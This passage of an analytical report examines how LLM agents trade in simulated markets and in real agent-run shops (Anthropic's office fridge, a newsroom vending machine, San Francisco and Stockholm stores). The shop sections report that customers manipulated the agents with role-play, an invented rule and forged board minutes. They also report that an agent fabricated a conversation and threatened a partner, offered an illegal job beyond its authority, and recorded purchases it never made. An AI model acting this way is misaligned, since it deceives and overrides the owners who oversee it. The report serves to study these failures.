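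An experimenter could change the market in four ways to tell the explanations apart.

| Change | Shallow search | Credulity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent the true range of prices | Still takes the first offer | Looks further if the range contradicts the seller | Looks further if the offer is poor |
| Remove sellers' claims about their prices | Still takes the first offer | Looks further | Still takes the first offer |
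| Guarantee that the first offer stays open | Still takes the first offer | Still takes the first offer | Looks further if it feared losing the offer |
| Show all the offers at once | Takes the best | Takes the one with the most attractive claim | Takes the best |

If an agent took the first offer in the last test, which included no claims to sway it, it would be favoring whatever it read first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found this bias to be strong among shopping agents and argues that any study based on agents' choices must control for it.

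The existing evidence points mostly to shallow search. Bansal and colleagues told each customer's agent the average total price of the items it wanted, so the agent had some idea of what a good offer was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list and still favored the first proposal, so reluctance to deal with strangers can't explain that preference. The models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025. The bias reported in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) suggests that order still matters, although that study did not repeat the test with proposals arriving one after another.

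### Repairs the buyer can't judge

A driver whose car makes a strange noise often can't tell whether it needs a minor repair or a major one. Economists call services like this credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) recreated a laboratory market for credence goods with GPT-5.1 agents as the buyers and sellers.

In each round, four sellers post prices for a minor and a major repair, and four buyers each choose a seller or stay out. Half of all problems are big and half are small, and only the sellers can tell them apart. A major repair fixes either kind and costs the seller 6. A minor repair fixes only small problems and costs 2. A fixed problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out gets 1.6. With no rules, a seller can do the minor repair and charge for the major one.

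Erlei and Meub added two rules. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which repair the seller did, so the seller must charge the matching price. Under liability, the seller must fix the problem. They also told some sellers to maximize their own payoff, some to care only about fairness, and some to maximize the two sides' combined payoff. A fourth group received no stated goal.

When the agents met only once and there were no rules, buyers stayed out unless the sellers were maximizing the combined payoff and charged very little. Staying out was the right choice with self-interested sellers and sellers without a stated goal, because they always planned to do the minor repair and charge the major price, which averaged 7 or 8. A minor repair fixes only half of all problems, so it is worth 5 on average, and a buyer who paid 8 for it would lose 3.

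However, the same caution reduced buyers' gains when sellers had instructions to be fair. These sellers charged about 4 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, and they were mostly honest, so an average buyer would have gained 4 by entering, compared with 1.6 by staying out. Buyers saw only the prices, which were similar to those of the dishonest sellers. At these prices, buyers do better by entering only if at least about two thirds of sellers are honest.

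Under verifiability, the buyers made mistakes by trusting too much in some cases and too little in others. Sellers without a stated goal charged 4 for a minor repair and 7 for a major one. They earned 2 on a minor repair and 1 on a major one, so they had a reason to do only minor repairs, and they did. Every buyer entered, though buyers could expect only 5 − 4 = 1, less than they would get by staying out. Sellers instructed to be fair charged 6 and 8 and did the right repair for big problems. Buyers would gain 3 on average from an honest seller at these prices, but every buyer stayed out.

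The buyers seem to have looked at whether prices were low and ignored what the difference between the prices would lead a seller to do. This is closer to poor bargaining skill than to too much trust or too much caution, neither of which explains both choices. The buyers chose this way even though they had correctly answered test questions about the rules.

### Returning to a dishonest seller

Erlei and Meub also let the same agents meet for 16 rounds. With no rules, prices fell at first, and nearly all buyers were entering the market by the fourth round. Self-interested sellers and sellers without a stated goal kept doing minor repairs for nearly every big problem. The buyers didn't punish them, even when they could recognize a seller from earlier rounds.

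A buyer facing sellers who always do the minor repair should pay no more than 3.4, because 5 − 3.4 equals the 1.6 it gets by staying out. With no rules, buyers paid these sellers between 3.9 and 4.7 on average. With verifiability, they paid between 2.7 and 2.9, so buying was worthwhile even from a seller who always cheated.

The incomes in the paper do not follow this pattern. Most of the difference seems to come from how many buyers happened to have small problems. The table shows the reported average buyer income per round, and what it would have been with the same prices, participation and cheating if exactly half the problems had been small. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter that used almost the same setup.

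| Market | People | Agents, sellers with no stated goal | The same, at even odds | Agents, self-interested sellers | The same, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, anonymous sellers | 1.21 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 2.50 | 1.24 |
| No rules, recognizable sellers | 0.94 | 2.87 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Verifiability, anonymous sellers | 2.18 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 2.38 |
| Verifiability, recognizable sellers | 2.59 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

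The even-odds calculation comes within 0.15 of the reported incomes for people, and even closer for agents whose sellers were told to be fair or to maximize the combined payoff. The other agents could have earned their reported incomes only if the share of small problems among buyers who entered ranged from about 40% to 73%. That range is too wide to arise by chance in 15 independent markets per condition, so the markets may have reused the same random draws.

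In the reported figures, agents did worse than they would have by staying out in only two of the 16 combinations of four markets and four seller goals. People did worse than by staying out in both markets with no rules. At even odds, agents facing the two less honest groups of sellers would have fallen below 1.6 in every market with no rules and stayed above it in every market with verifiability, and so would people.

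This changes how to read two of the paper's conclusions. Erlei and Meub find that recognizable sellers hurt buyers in one case and helped them in another, but both effects mostly disappear at even odds. They also conclude that verifiability does little for agents. It did little to make sellers honest, but it lowered prices enough to benefit buyers.

With no rules, a maxmin buyer that assumed every seller would cheat would have refused these prices and earned more. The agents trusted the sellers too much, but the sellers had made no claims, so credulity in the strict sense wasn't the cause. People also trusted too much, paying 5.35 on average to anonymous sellers who left 73% of big problems unfixed.

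Agents differed from people mainly in how they chose among sellers. When sellers were anonymous and there were no rules or stated goal, a seller with any buyers had about three of the four buyers in the market. In the human experiment, such a seller had about 1.5. A seller could therefore win most of the market by slightly undercutting the others, and still cheat.

Erlei and Meub tested liability only in markets where the agents met once. Every buyer entered these markets. Self-interested sellers charged 8 for either repair, which left a buyer with a gain of 2, only 0.4 more than from staying out. The sellers' costs averaged 4, so they made an average profit of 4 per repair. These buyers didn't lose by entering, but they got far less than half of the gains from trade.

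### Counterfeits and warranties

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who can misdescribe their goods. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality item costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. A seller who sells a low-quality item as high-quality gains 6, compared with 4 for an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer loses 4. Buyers rate sellers after each purchase.

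In some markets, a seller could also back a claim with a warranty by depositing 8 for a high-quality item. A buyer who received a counterfeit could pay 1 to challenge the sale and collect the deposit, and the seller would lose 2 on the sale.

| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Counterfeits sold | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
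| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

The experiment shows much more about sellers than about buyers. Lei and colleagues gave buyers effectively unlimited budgets, and the buyers bought every item on sale. Sellers could therefore cheat without losing customers, and ratings had no effect on their sales. The researchers designed the experiment this way to isolate how sellers respond to the rules.

The totals suggest that buying everything was mostly sensible, even though it looks credulous. Each kind of sale adds a known amount to profits and gains, so the number of each kind can be worked out from the totals. With ratings only, buyers bought about 216 genuine high-quality items, 95 low-quality ones and 46 counterfeits. About 17% of the items advertised as high-quality were counterfeit. A buyer gained 4 from a genuine high-quality item and lost 4 on a counterfeit, so it gained about 2.6 on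 average by believing that an item was high-quality.

Lei and colleagues also calculate what buyers should do if every seller maximizes profit. Such sellers would always cheat, so buyers should refuse every high-quality item without a warranty, and only low-quality goods would trade. This advice would have been overcautious in the actual market, where sellers running on GPT-4o were more honest. Buyers who followed it would have turned down 216 good purchases to avoid 46 bad ones.

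Warranties reduced cheating but did not stop it. The totals for that market are consistent with buyers never winning a challenge, because each successful challenge would have narrowed the gap between sellers' profits and buyers' gains. Either the totals omit the deposits that changed hands, or buyers did not successfully challenge the 14 counterfeits. Sellers may have sold these without a warranty, which should have warned buyers, or buyers may not have bothered to challenge. Either way, the warranties seem to have worked by deterring sellers from cheating. The experiments on safeguards address whether other market rules protect buyers' agents.

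### Sellers who adapt to agents

In some of these markets, sellers could learn from earlier rounds, but every buyer was an agent from the start. In real markets, some customers will have agents and others won't, and sellers are likely to change their prices and terms as more customers get agents. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market to study this shift. Six sellers run by a language model advertise a low daily rate and make up the difference with two fees, one for returning the car without enough fuel and one for an optional extra that the contract selects by default. Customers can cancel the extra online before a deadline stated deep in the small print.

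The simulated customers read the terms on 82.5% of days, far more often than real people do, so they weren't naive. But they canceled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. The share rose to 97% when an assistant could cancel for them, and to 93% when it could only give advice. On about one day in six, customers without an assistant never managed to book a car and had to pay for taxis.

These customers lost money because they had read about the fee but did not act in time. They had not believed a false claim or avoided an unknown risk. Their failure is closest to losing track of instructions, except that they had never received any instruction about the fee.

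When Huang and Xiao gave assistants to half the customers and kept the sellers' terms fixed, those customers saved $13.70 a day. Once the sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate by $4.40 on average and cut their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $5.00 came from cheaper bills and $3.70 from completing the booking.

In economic theory, customers without assistants might pay for this through higher rates. In the simulation, their spending rose by only $0.38 a day, with a margin of error of ±$0.94. But they paid more in versions of the market where sellers defended their fees more aggressively.

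Sellers could also make cancellation harder. When a customer could cancel only by phone, the share of timely cancellations with an assistant fell to at most 13%. The seller had blocked the assistant's way of acting without deceiving it or making it suspicious. The customers and their assistants ran on one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, so another model might have booked cars more reliably without help.

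Sellers can also learn how much a buyer will pay by watching how its agent shops. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer's agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. The buyer's agent had either a confidential dollar budget or only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product. Each description was meant to suggest one of six budgets between $50 and $500. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

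The estimates rose by almost exactly a dollar for each extra dollar of intended budget with a description, but by only 21 cents with a confidential budget. Removing details of the customer's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversations barely changed the result. The agents revealed their customers' budgets through the features they asked about and how they reacted to prices.

A seller could use this information without lying, and a more skeptical agent would leak just as much, because the leak comes from representing its principal faithfully. The information would be most useful to a seller who posts a single price. In the earlier bargaining experiments, knowing the other side's limit helped agents that could make one firm demand but often did not help those that traded concessions.

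Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could infer, not what the customer ended up paying. The estimates were off by $48 on average, a large error for a customer with a $50 budget. A seller that charged its exact estimate would often ask too much and lose the sale, so it would have to charge less and leave the customer some of the surplus.

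## Shops run by agents among real customers

In the simulated markets, researchers decided what every customer wanted, but real customers have their own aims. Some customers of Anthropic's office shop were mainly trying to get things for free. Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Andon Labs has since opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both managed by agents.

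The causes of the losses are harder to identify in these shops than in the laboratory because nobody reran a sale with one thing changed. But the agents worked for weeks or months, handled real money, and dealt with customers who could try anything.

### A fridge in the office

The first shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius, on Slack. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money.

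Much of the trouble started with simple requests from customers. According to Anthropic, employees talked the agent into giving out many discount codes, and it let other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Some customers may have lied to support their requests, but it seems they didn't need to.

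The agent gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. To break even on discounted sales, the shop would have to mark its goods up by a third, so a drink that cost it $1.50 would need a list price of $2.00. The agent agreed with the criticism and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

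The agent's return to discounts fits a tendency to go along with whoever is speaking, since it agreed with a critic of discounts and then went back to pleasing customers who liked them. The agent may also have lost track of its decision. Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase. The agent had to rely on its own notes, and it may not have recorded the plan or looked it up afterwards.

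The shop's value fell most sharply because the agent bought many metal cubes and then offered them for less than it had paid. The orders began when one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. The agent quoted prices without doing any research. Nobody had to deceive it about the cubes' value, and it could have avoided the loss by checking its own purchase prices, so shallow search explains this case at least as well as eagerness to please.

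The agent also passed up an easy profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The offer might have been a joke, but the agent could have asked for the money first. Even without payment up front or any other buyers, ordering the drinks made sense as long as the chance that the customer would pay was above 15%. The agent's reply gave no sign that it had weighed this risk, so it probably overlooked the opportunity rather than turning it down out of caution.

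The agent was generally slow to raise prices, and did so because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a type of mandarin from $2.50 to $2.95. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to an employee fridge that offered the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

At one point the agent trusted its business partner, Andon Labs, too little. On March 31, 2025, it made up a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The same agent gave in to customers who had reasons to mislead it, so calling it too trusting would describe only part of its behavior.

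### The vote and the onion contract

For the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also added better tools and a supervising agent called the CEO, and unprofitable weeks became rare. However, it added no new defenses against manipulation, and its employees moved on from asking for discounts to more inventive tricks.

One of these tricks exploited a vote to name the supervising agent, the shop's CEO. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Without offering any evidence, another employee convinced the shop's agent that their entire part of the company had voted for this name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". The shop's agent confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic's staff had to restore the supervising agent.

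Believing the unsupported claim should only have led the agent to count more votes for a name, which would not have harmed the shop. It led to a change of management because the agent was also confused about what people were voting on.

The onion contract involved no lie. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The supervising agent welcomed the idea and proposed a baseline of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and the supervising agent then canceled the plan.

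Even if the contract had been legal, it would have been a poor deal for the shop. At $0.80 a pound the shop would have owed the customer $60, and at $0.50 the customer would have owed the shop $60. That bet was fair only if $0.65 was a good estimate of the January price, and the agent had taken that figure from the middle of one wholesaler's current range. It also charged nothing for taking on the risk. More caution would have helped here, since an agent that followed the maxmin rule and thought the average January price might be even slightly above $0.65 would have refused.

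Another employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. The agent asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. On its own initiative, it then tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was illegal because it was well below California's minimum wage. When another colleague said it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway. The report of theft may have been true, and believing it did no harm.

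Employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below market value. They got the agent to end all its messages with a particular emoji, which cost the shop nothing but is a clear example of compliance.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees grew tired of testing the shop, so in mid-November 2025 the company lent the agent to journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, published an account by Joanna Stern, the Journal writer who stocked the machine. The machine had no locks or sensors, so customers paid on the honor system and the agent's only information was what people told it.

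The Journal first tested the phase-one version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. While only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, the agent stuck to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined, and the agent became less resistant as they negotiated with it.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. It eventually accepted the role and announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Long's persistence probably mattered more than her story. A language model can play a part without believing it, and the story alone didn't justify free snacks, since Soviet vending machines took coins.

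Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told the agent that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero, although Barry had invented the rule. Even a real privacy rule would not have required a shop to give away its stock, so believing the false claim does not fully explain the agent's decision.

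Around the same time, people talked the agent into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and it gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although Stern's team later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic replaced this agent with the phase-two version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and worked under the supervising agent. For a while the new version refused price cuts and special orders. Long then sent it a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring fun and joy to the Journal's employees. She also forged the minutes of a board meeting, listing people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervising agent's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales. The shop's agent passed this on to the supervising agent, which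 accepted the decision after some discussion, and everything was free again.

This is the clearest case in any of the shops of an agent trusting too much. The papers came from a customer who stood to gain free goods, and the agent could presumably have asked Andon Labs whether the board existed. If the agent believed the papers, it had a reason to obey them, because a real board could have overruled a manager.

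Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who said that the office machine was doing so well after six months that it became a bit boring. He also doubted that humans could now do much better. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent did well partly because employees had grown tired of pressing it for deals. In the newsroom, nearly the same agent faced dozens of people who were new to it and eager to outwit it, and it gave everything away. An agent's profit in one shop is therefore a poor guide to its profit in another with different customers.

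### A store in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in a wealthy part of San Francisco. The company gave its agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. Customers pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna.

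Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes an early visitor, Elliot Lee, who knew about the experiment and tried much the same thing as Anthropic's employees. He tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out how Luna set its prices. Luna gave him no discount and would not reveal its margins. Lee thought the model held up better than he had expected.

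Nobody has published the facts needed to tell whether the refusal was good business or a missed sale. Suppose the hoodie cost the store $30 and Lee would have paid $60. The store would have earned $30 at that price, compared with $45 at the full price of $75. Leaving aside the effect on other customers, refusing was the better choice only if there was more than a two-thirds chance that he would pay full price. A store employee told Axios that they weren't pushing sales, so the agent may have had little reason to make concessions.

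The store has lost money without anyone having to trick Luna. When the store opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, the store's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months of rent would be $37,500, almost all of the $40,000 decline. But the employee who spoke to Axios said that the store's backers were paying for rent and operations, so it is unclear whether the rent came out of this money.

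Luna has also been too lenient with its staff. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have done this much sooner.

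The policy was still in Luna's memory, but nothing prompted the agent to look for it. Even without a written rule, 17 late arrivals were enough reason to act, and Luna's repeated warnings show that it was tracking the lateness. The forgotten policy therefore can't be the whole explanation. An agent that tends to avoid refusing people might have behaved the same way.

### A café in Stockholm and a forged letter

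The Stockholm café also opened in April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told it to make a profit, to be friendly and easygoing, and to work out the details itself. By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*. Much of the spending went on one-time setup costs.

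The Gemini agent running the café spent some of the money on things the café couldn't use. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the agent's limited context window, saying the agent forgets old orders once they fall outside it.

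This could explain repeated orders, but it doesn't explain all of the strange ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. These look like mistakes about how kitchens work, and no supplier seems to have talked the agent into them.

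The café was still not making a profit in November 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. With so few sales, even an agent that negotiated perfectly would have struggled to cover its own costs.

Andon Labs also let about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* test Vendo, an agent meant to buy essentials for conference attendees. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead, which mentioned senior *Fortune* staff and included an instruction to treat a request as officially approved. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused requests for firearms, marijuana and edible insects.

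Vendo may have refused because of what the forged letter asked for, so its refusal doesn't necessarily show that it was better at spotting a forgery than the Journal's agent. Petersson responded to the test by saying he was relieved that it wasn't so easy to get illegal goods from an AI. If the letter was meant to authorize something illegal, Vendo could have refused without judging whether it was genuine. The Journal's forged minutes asked only for free snacks, which a model's safety training gives it no reason to refuse. The office agent behaved similarly in phase one, when it turned down orders for sensitive items but handed out discounts.

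Vendo had trouble with ordinary orders. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ended up ordering everything the night before the conference, and the items arrived just in time.

### Sorting the incidents

The table sorts the losses and near misses by whether the agent believed a false claim (credulity), granted a request without holding any false belief (compliance), refused a profitable offer (possibly caution), or lost track of its goal over a long conversation or months of work (lost context). Two incidents fit none of these categories, and each incident could have a second cause.

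| Incident | Best fit | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Office, phase one: discount codes and free items | Request granted without any false belief | Some customers may have told a false story |
| Office, phase one: metal cubes offered below cost | Request granted without any false belief | The agent never checked its costs |
| Office, phase one: discounts restored within days | Goal lost over a long conversation | The agent granted new requests |
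| Office, phase one: $100 offer for $15 drinks | Profitable offer refused | The agent put it off without weighing it |
| Office, phase two: claim about the vote | False claim believed | Confusion about the vote did the real damage |
| Office, phase two: onion contract | Request granted without any false belief | The agent did not know the law |
| Office, phase two: $10-an-hour security job | None of the four | The report of theft may have been true |
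| Newsroom: free-for-all after 140 messages | Goal lost over a long conversation | Role-play, or giving in to persistence |
| Newsroom: prices cut to zero under a fake rule | False claim believed | The rule did not call for free goods, so partly compliance |
| Newsroom: PlayStation bought and given away | Request granted without any false belief | The agent may have believed the marketing argument |
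| Newsroom: forged board papers | False claim believed | A long chat history may have weakened its rules |
| San Francisco: late worker kept on for months | Goal lost over a long conversation | Reluctance to refuse people |
| Stockholm: eggs, gloves and canned tomatoes | None of the four | Poor judgment, and forgotten orders |

False claims appear in only three of the thirteen rows, and in two of those the claim alone would not have caused the damage. In four rows, an agent simply agreed to something. Only one row, the offer for the drinks, involves a refusal that cost money, and caution probably wasn't the reason for it.

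### Helpfulness as an explanation

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in its shop come from training the models to be helpful. It compares the agent's business decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice.

Such training could plausibly make an agent both too compliant and too trusting. A chat assistant usually works for the person typing, who rarely has a reason to deceive it, so doing what that person asks and believing what they say are good habits. An agent that treats customers the same way could grant a discount just because a customer asks, and could also accept forged minutes.

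The strongest evidence for this explanation is that many requests succeeded without any supporting claim. The eagerness to please also persisted from Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, although the newer models were better at finding suppliers and setting prices. If the problem had been a general lack of business skill, it should have shrunk as those skills improved.

However, some of the agent's behavior helped no one. It didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for drinks, though the sale would have benefited both the customer and the shop. It also ignored a customer who explained that the Coke Zero was overpriced. Luna, which runs on a later Claude model, refused to bargain at all with Lee, though that is only one conversation.

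The newsroom agents refused price cuts at first but began granting them within days, though their training hadn't changed. Helpfulness may explain what an agent does once it stops refusing, but something else must explain the timing.

Anthropic has not published a test that isolates the effect of this training. One such test would give the same shop and the same scripted customers to two versions of a model, only one of which was trained to represent its principal against a counterparty. Another would have a customer argue for higher prices. An agent that gives discounts to please whoever is speaking should agree to higher prices about as readily.

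### A full context window

Anthropic and Andon Labs offered a different explanation for the collapse in the newsroom. They suggested that a model can more easily lose track of its goals and rules as instructions, conversations and history fill its context window. In the newsroom, customers wrote much of this text, so the model may have lost track of the owner's few instructions among hundreds of messages asking for the opposite.

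The order of events fits this explanation. The agent was strict while a few people were using the channel and gave in after nearly 70 had joined. Long needed more than 140 messages to persuade it. In Andon Labs' other businesses, agents also lost track of an attendance policy and of orders, even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

But a larger crowd could produce the same pattern even if the agent's memory were perfect. Suppose every attempt to get free goods has a 1% chance of working, however long the conversation has run. If five people try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. With 70 people it is about 50%, and the journalists tried many times. The agent set prices for the whole machine, so one success was enough to change them for everybody.

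The forged minutes fit the explanation less well. They suspended for-profit sales and the supervising agent's powers, so whoever forged them evidently expected the agents to know that both existed. The two agents discussed the change before accepting it. An agent that had forgotten its duty to make a profit would not have needed a board decision to release it. A long history may still have made the agents less careful about checking who had sent the papers.

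Two tests could separate these explanations. In the first, an experimenter could show the same forged minutes to a copy of the agent with no history. If that copy accepted them, a full context window was not necessary for the mistake. In the second, another copy could read hundreds of harmless messages before someone asked it for free snacks. If it gave the snacks away while a copy with no history refused, the length of the history alone would have made the agent less likely to follow its rules.

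### What the shops leave open

None of these shops had a control group. A human shopkeeper in the same newsroom might have given fewer things away, but nobody tested this. Anthropic also kept changing the office agent's tools and structure during phase two, so its improving profits can't be attributed to any single version. Employees got bored of pressing for deals during the same period, which would have raised profits by itself.

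The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's staff know how language models work, and many of them treated the shop as a game. The journalists were writing a story, and an agent that ordered a live fish gave them better material than one that sold chips at a fair price. Shoppers without these motives might accept the listed price, as most do in an ordinary shop. Criminals, however, would have stronger motives to exploit the agent than either group, and would not report their successes.

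The newsroom agent also had fewer guardrails than Anthropic's public Claude models, according to Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models. It isn't clear how much this mattered. If the missing guardrails mainly block dangerous requests, they would not have stopped the agent from giving away snacks, but if they also help a model resist prolonged persuasion, Long might have needed more time to persuade the public version.

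It is also unclear how many decisions the agents made alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the store's website written in the agent's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. But an employee of the store told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as though he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. People also stepped in when things went wrong, for example by warning the agents about the onion contract, so the recorded losses are probably smaller than they would have been without supervision.

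Most of the incidents come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Andon Labs wants to show where agents fail, and in September 2026 it announced a platform where other people can hand over their businesses to agents. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco store beyond marketing the start-up. Both companies have published embarrassing failures, but they and the journalists naturally pick the stories that are fun to tell. Without a count of all customer requests, nobody can say how often an agent refused a trick or what share of its losses came from lies.

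The stories probably leave out most missed sales. The Irn-Bru offer stood out because it was nearly seven times the online price. If the customer had offered $18 and received the same reply, the shop would have missed a small profit and probably no one would have written about it.

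## Stronger and weaker models compared

Anthropic's office shop got better results with newer models, but too much else changed to attribute the improvement to the models. Testing whether a better model gets better deals requires putting different models into the same market on behalf of the same people, as Anthropic did with its own staff in December 2025.

### A market for office clutter

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude briefly interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their answers became the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, and no human could step in. At the end, people brought in the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

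Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know about the two models until they had answered a survey. Only the trades from one all-Opus market went ahead. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

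Someone with a good snowboard to sell will probably do well with any agent. Anthropic could account for this because the same people offered the same items in all four markets. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku as an agent. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
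|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Opus was worth about 13% of the mean price of $20.05 to a seller and 12% to a buyer. The effect is an average in dollars, which expensive items influence most, so the mean is a better comparison than the $12 median, which would put the seller's $2.68 gain at more than a fifth. Anthropic adds that the price effects could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, because the agents themselves decided which sales took place.

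Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, probably because the two averages cover different items.

### Where the price gap came from

Random assignment supports the conclusion that Opus was the better trader. It does not show what Haiku did wrong, because a lower price is consistent with most of the explanations considered in this report.

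In one of Anthropic's examples, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35. Opus asked $60 for it, and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 difference, so Haiku lost most of the money by underpricing the ruby before any buyer had made an offer, without being deceived or pressured.

The other example is a broken folding bike. An agent buying for an employee called Rowan announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. In the version that Anthropic prints, both sides ran on Opus, the stronger model. The seller asked for about $75, the buyer offered $55, and they settled on $65. A Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The Opus buyer revealed Rowan's limit without being asked, and the Opus seller made little use of it.

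Haiku also closed fewer deals, whereas an agent that agrees to whatever it hears should close more deals at worse prices. Caution fits somewhat better, since a cautious agent may both refuse uncertain offers and settle early. But the agents had little to fear, because the sellers were colleagues who would meet the buyers in person. Poor bargaining and shallow search also fit, since Haiku may have set bad prices and missed some listings that its principal would have liked.

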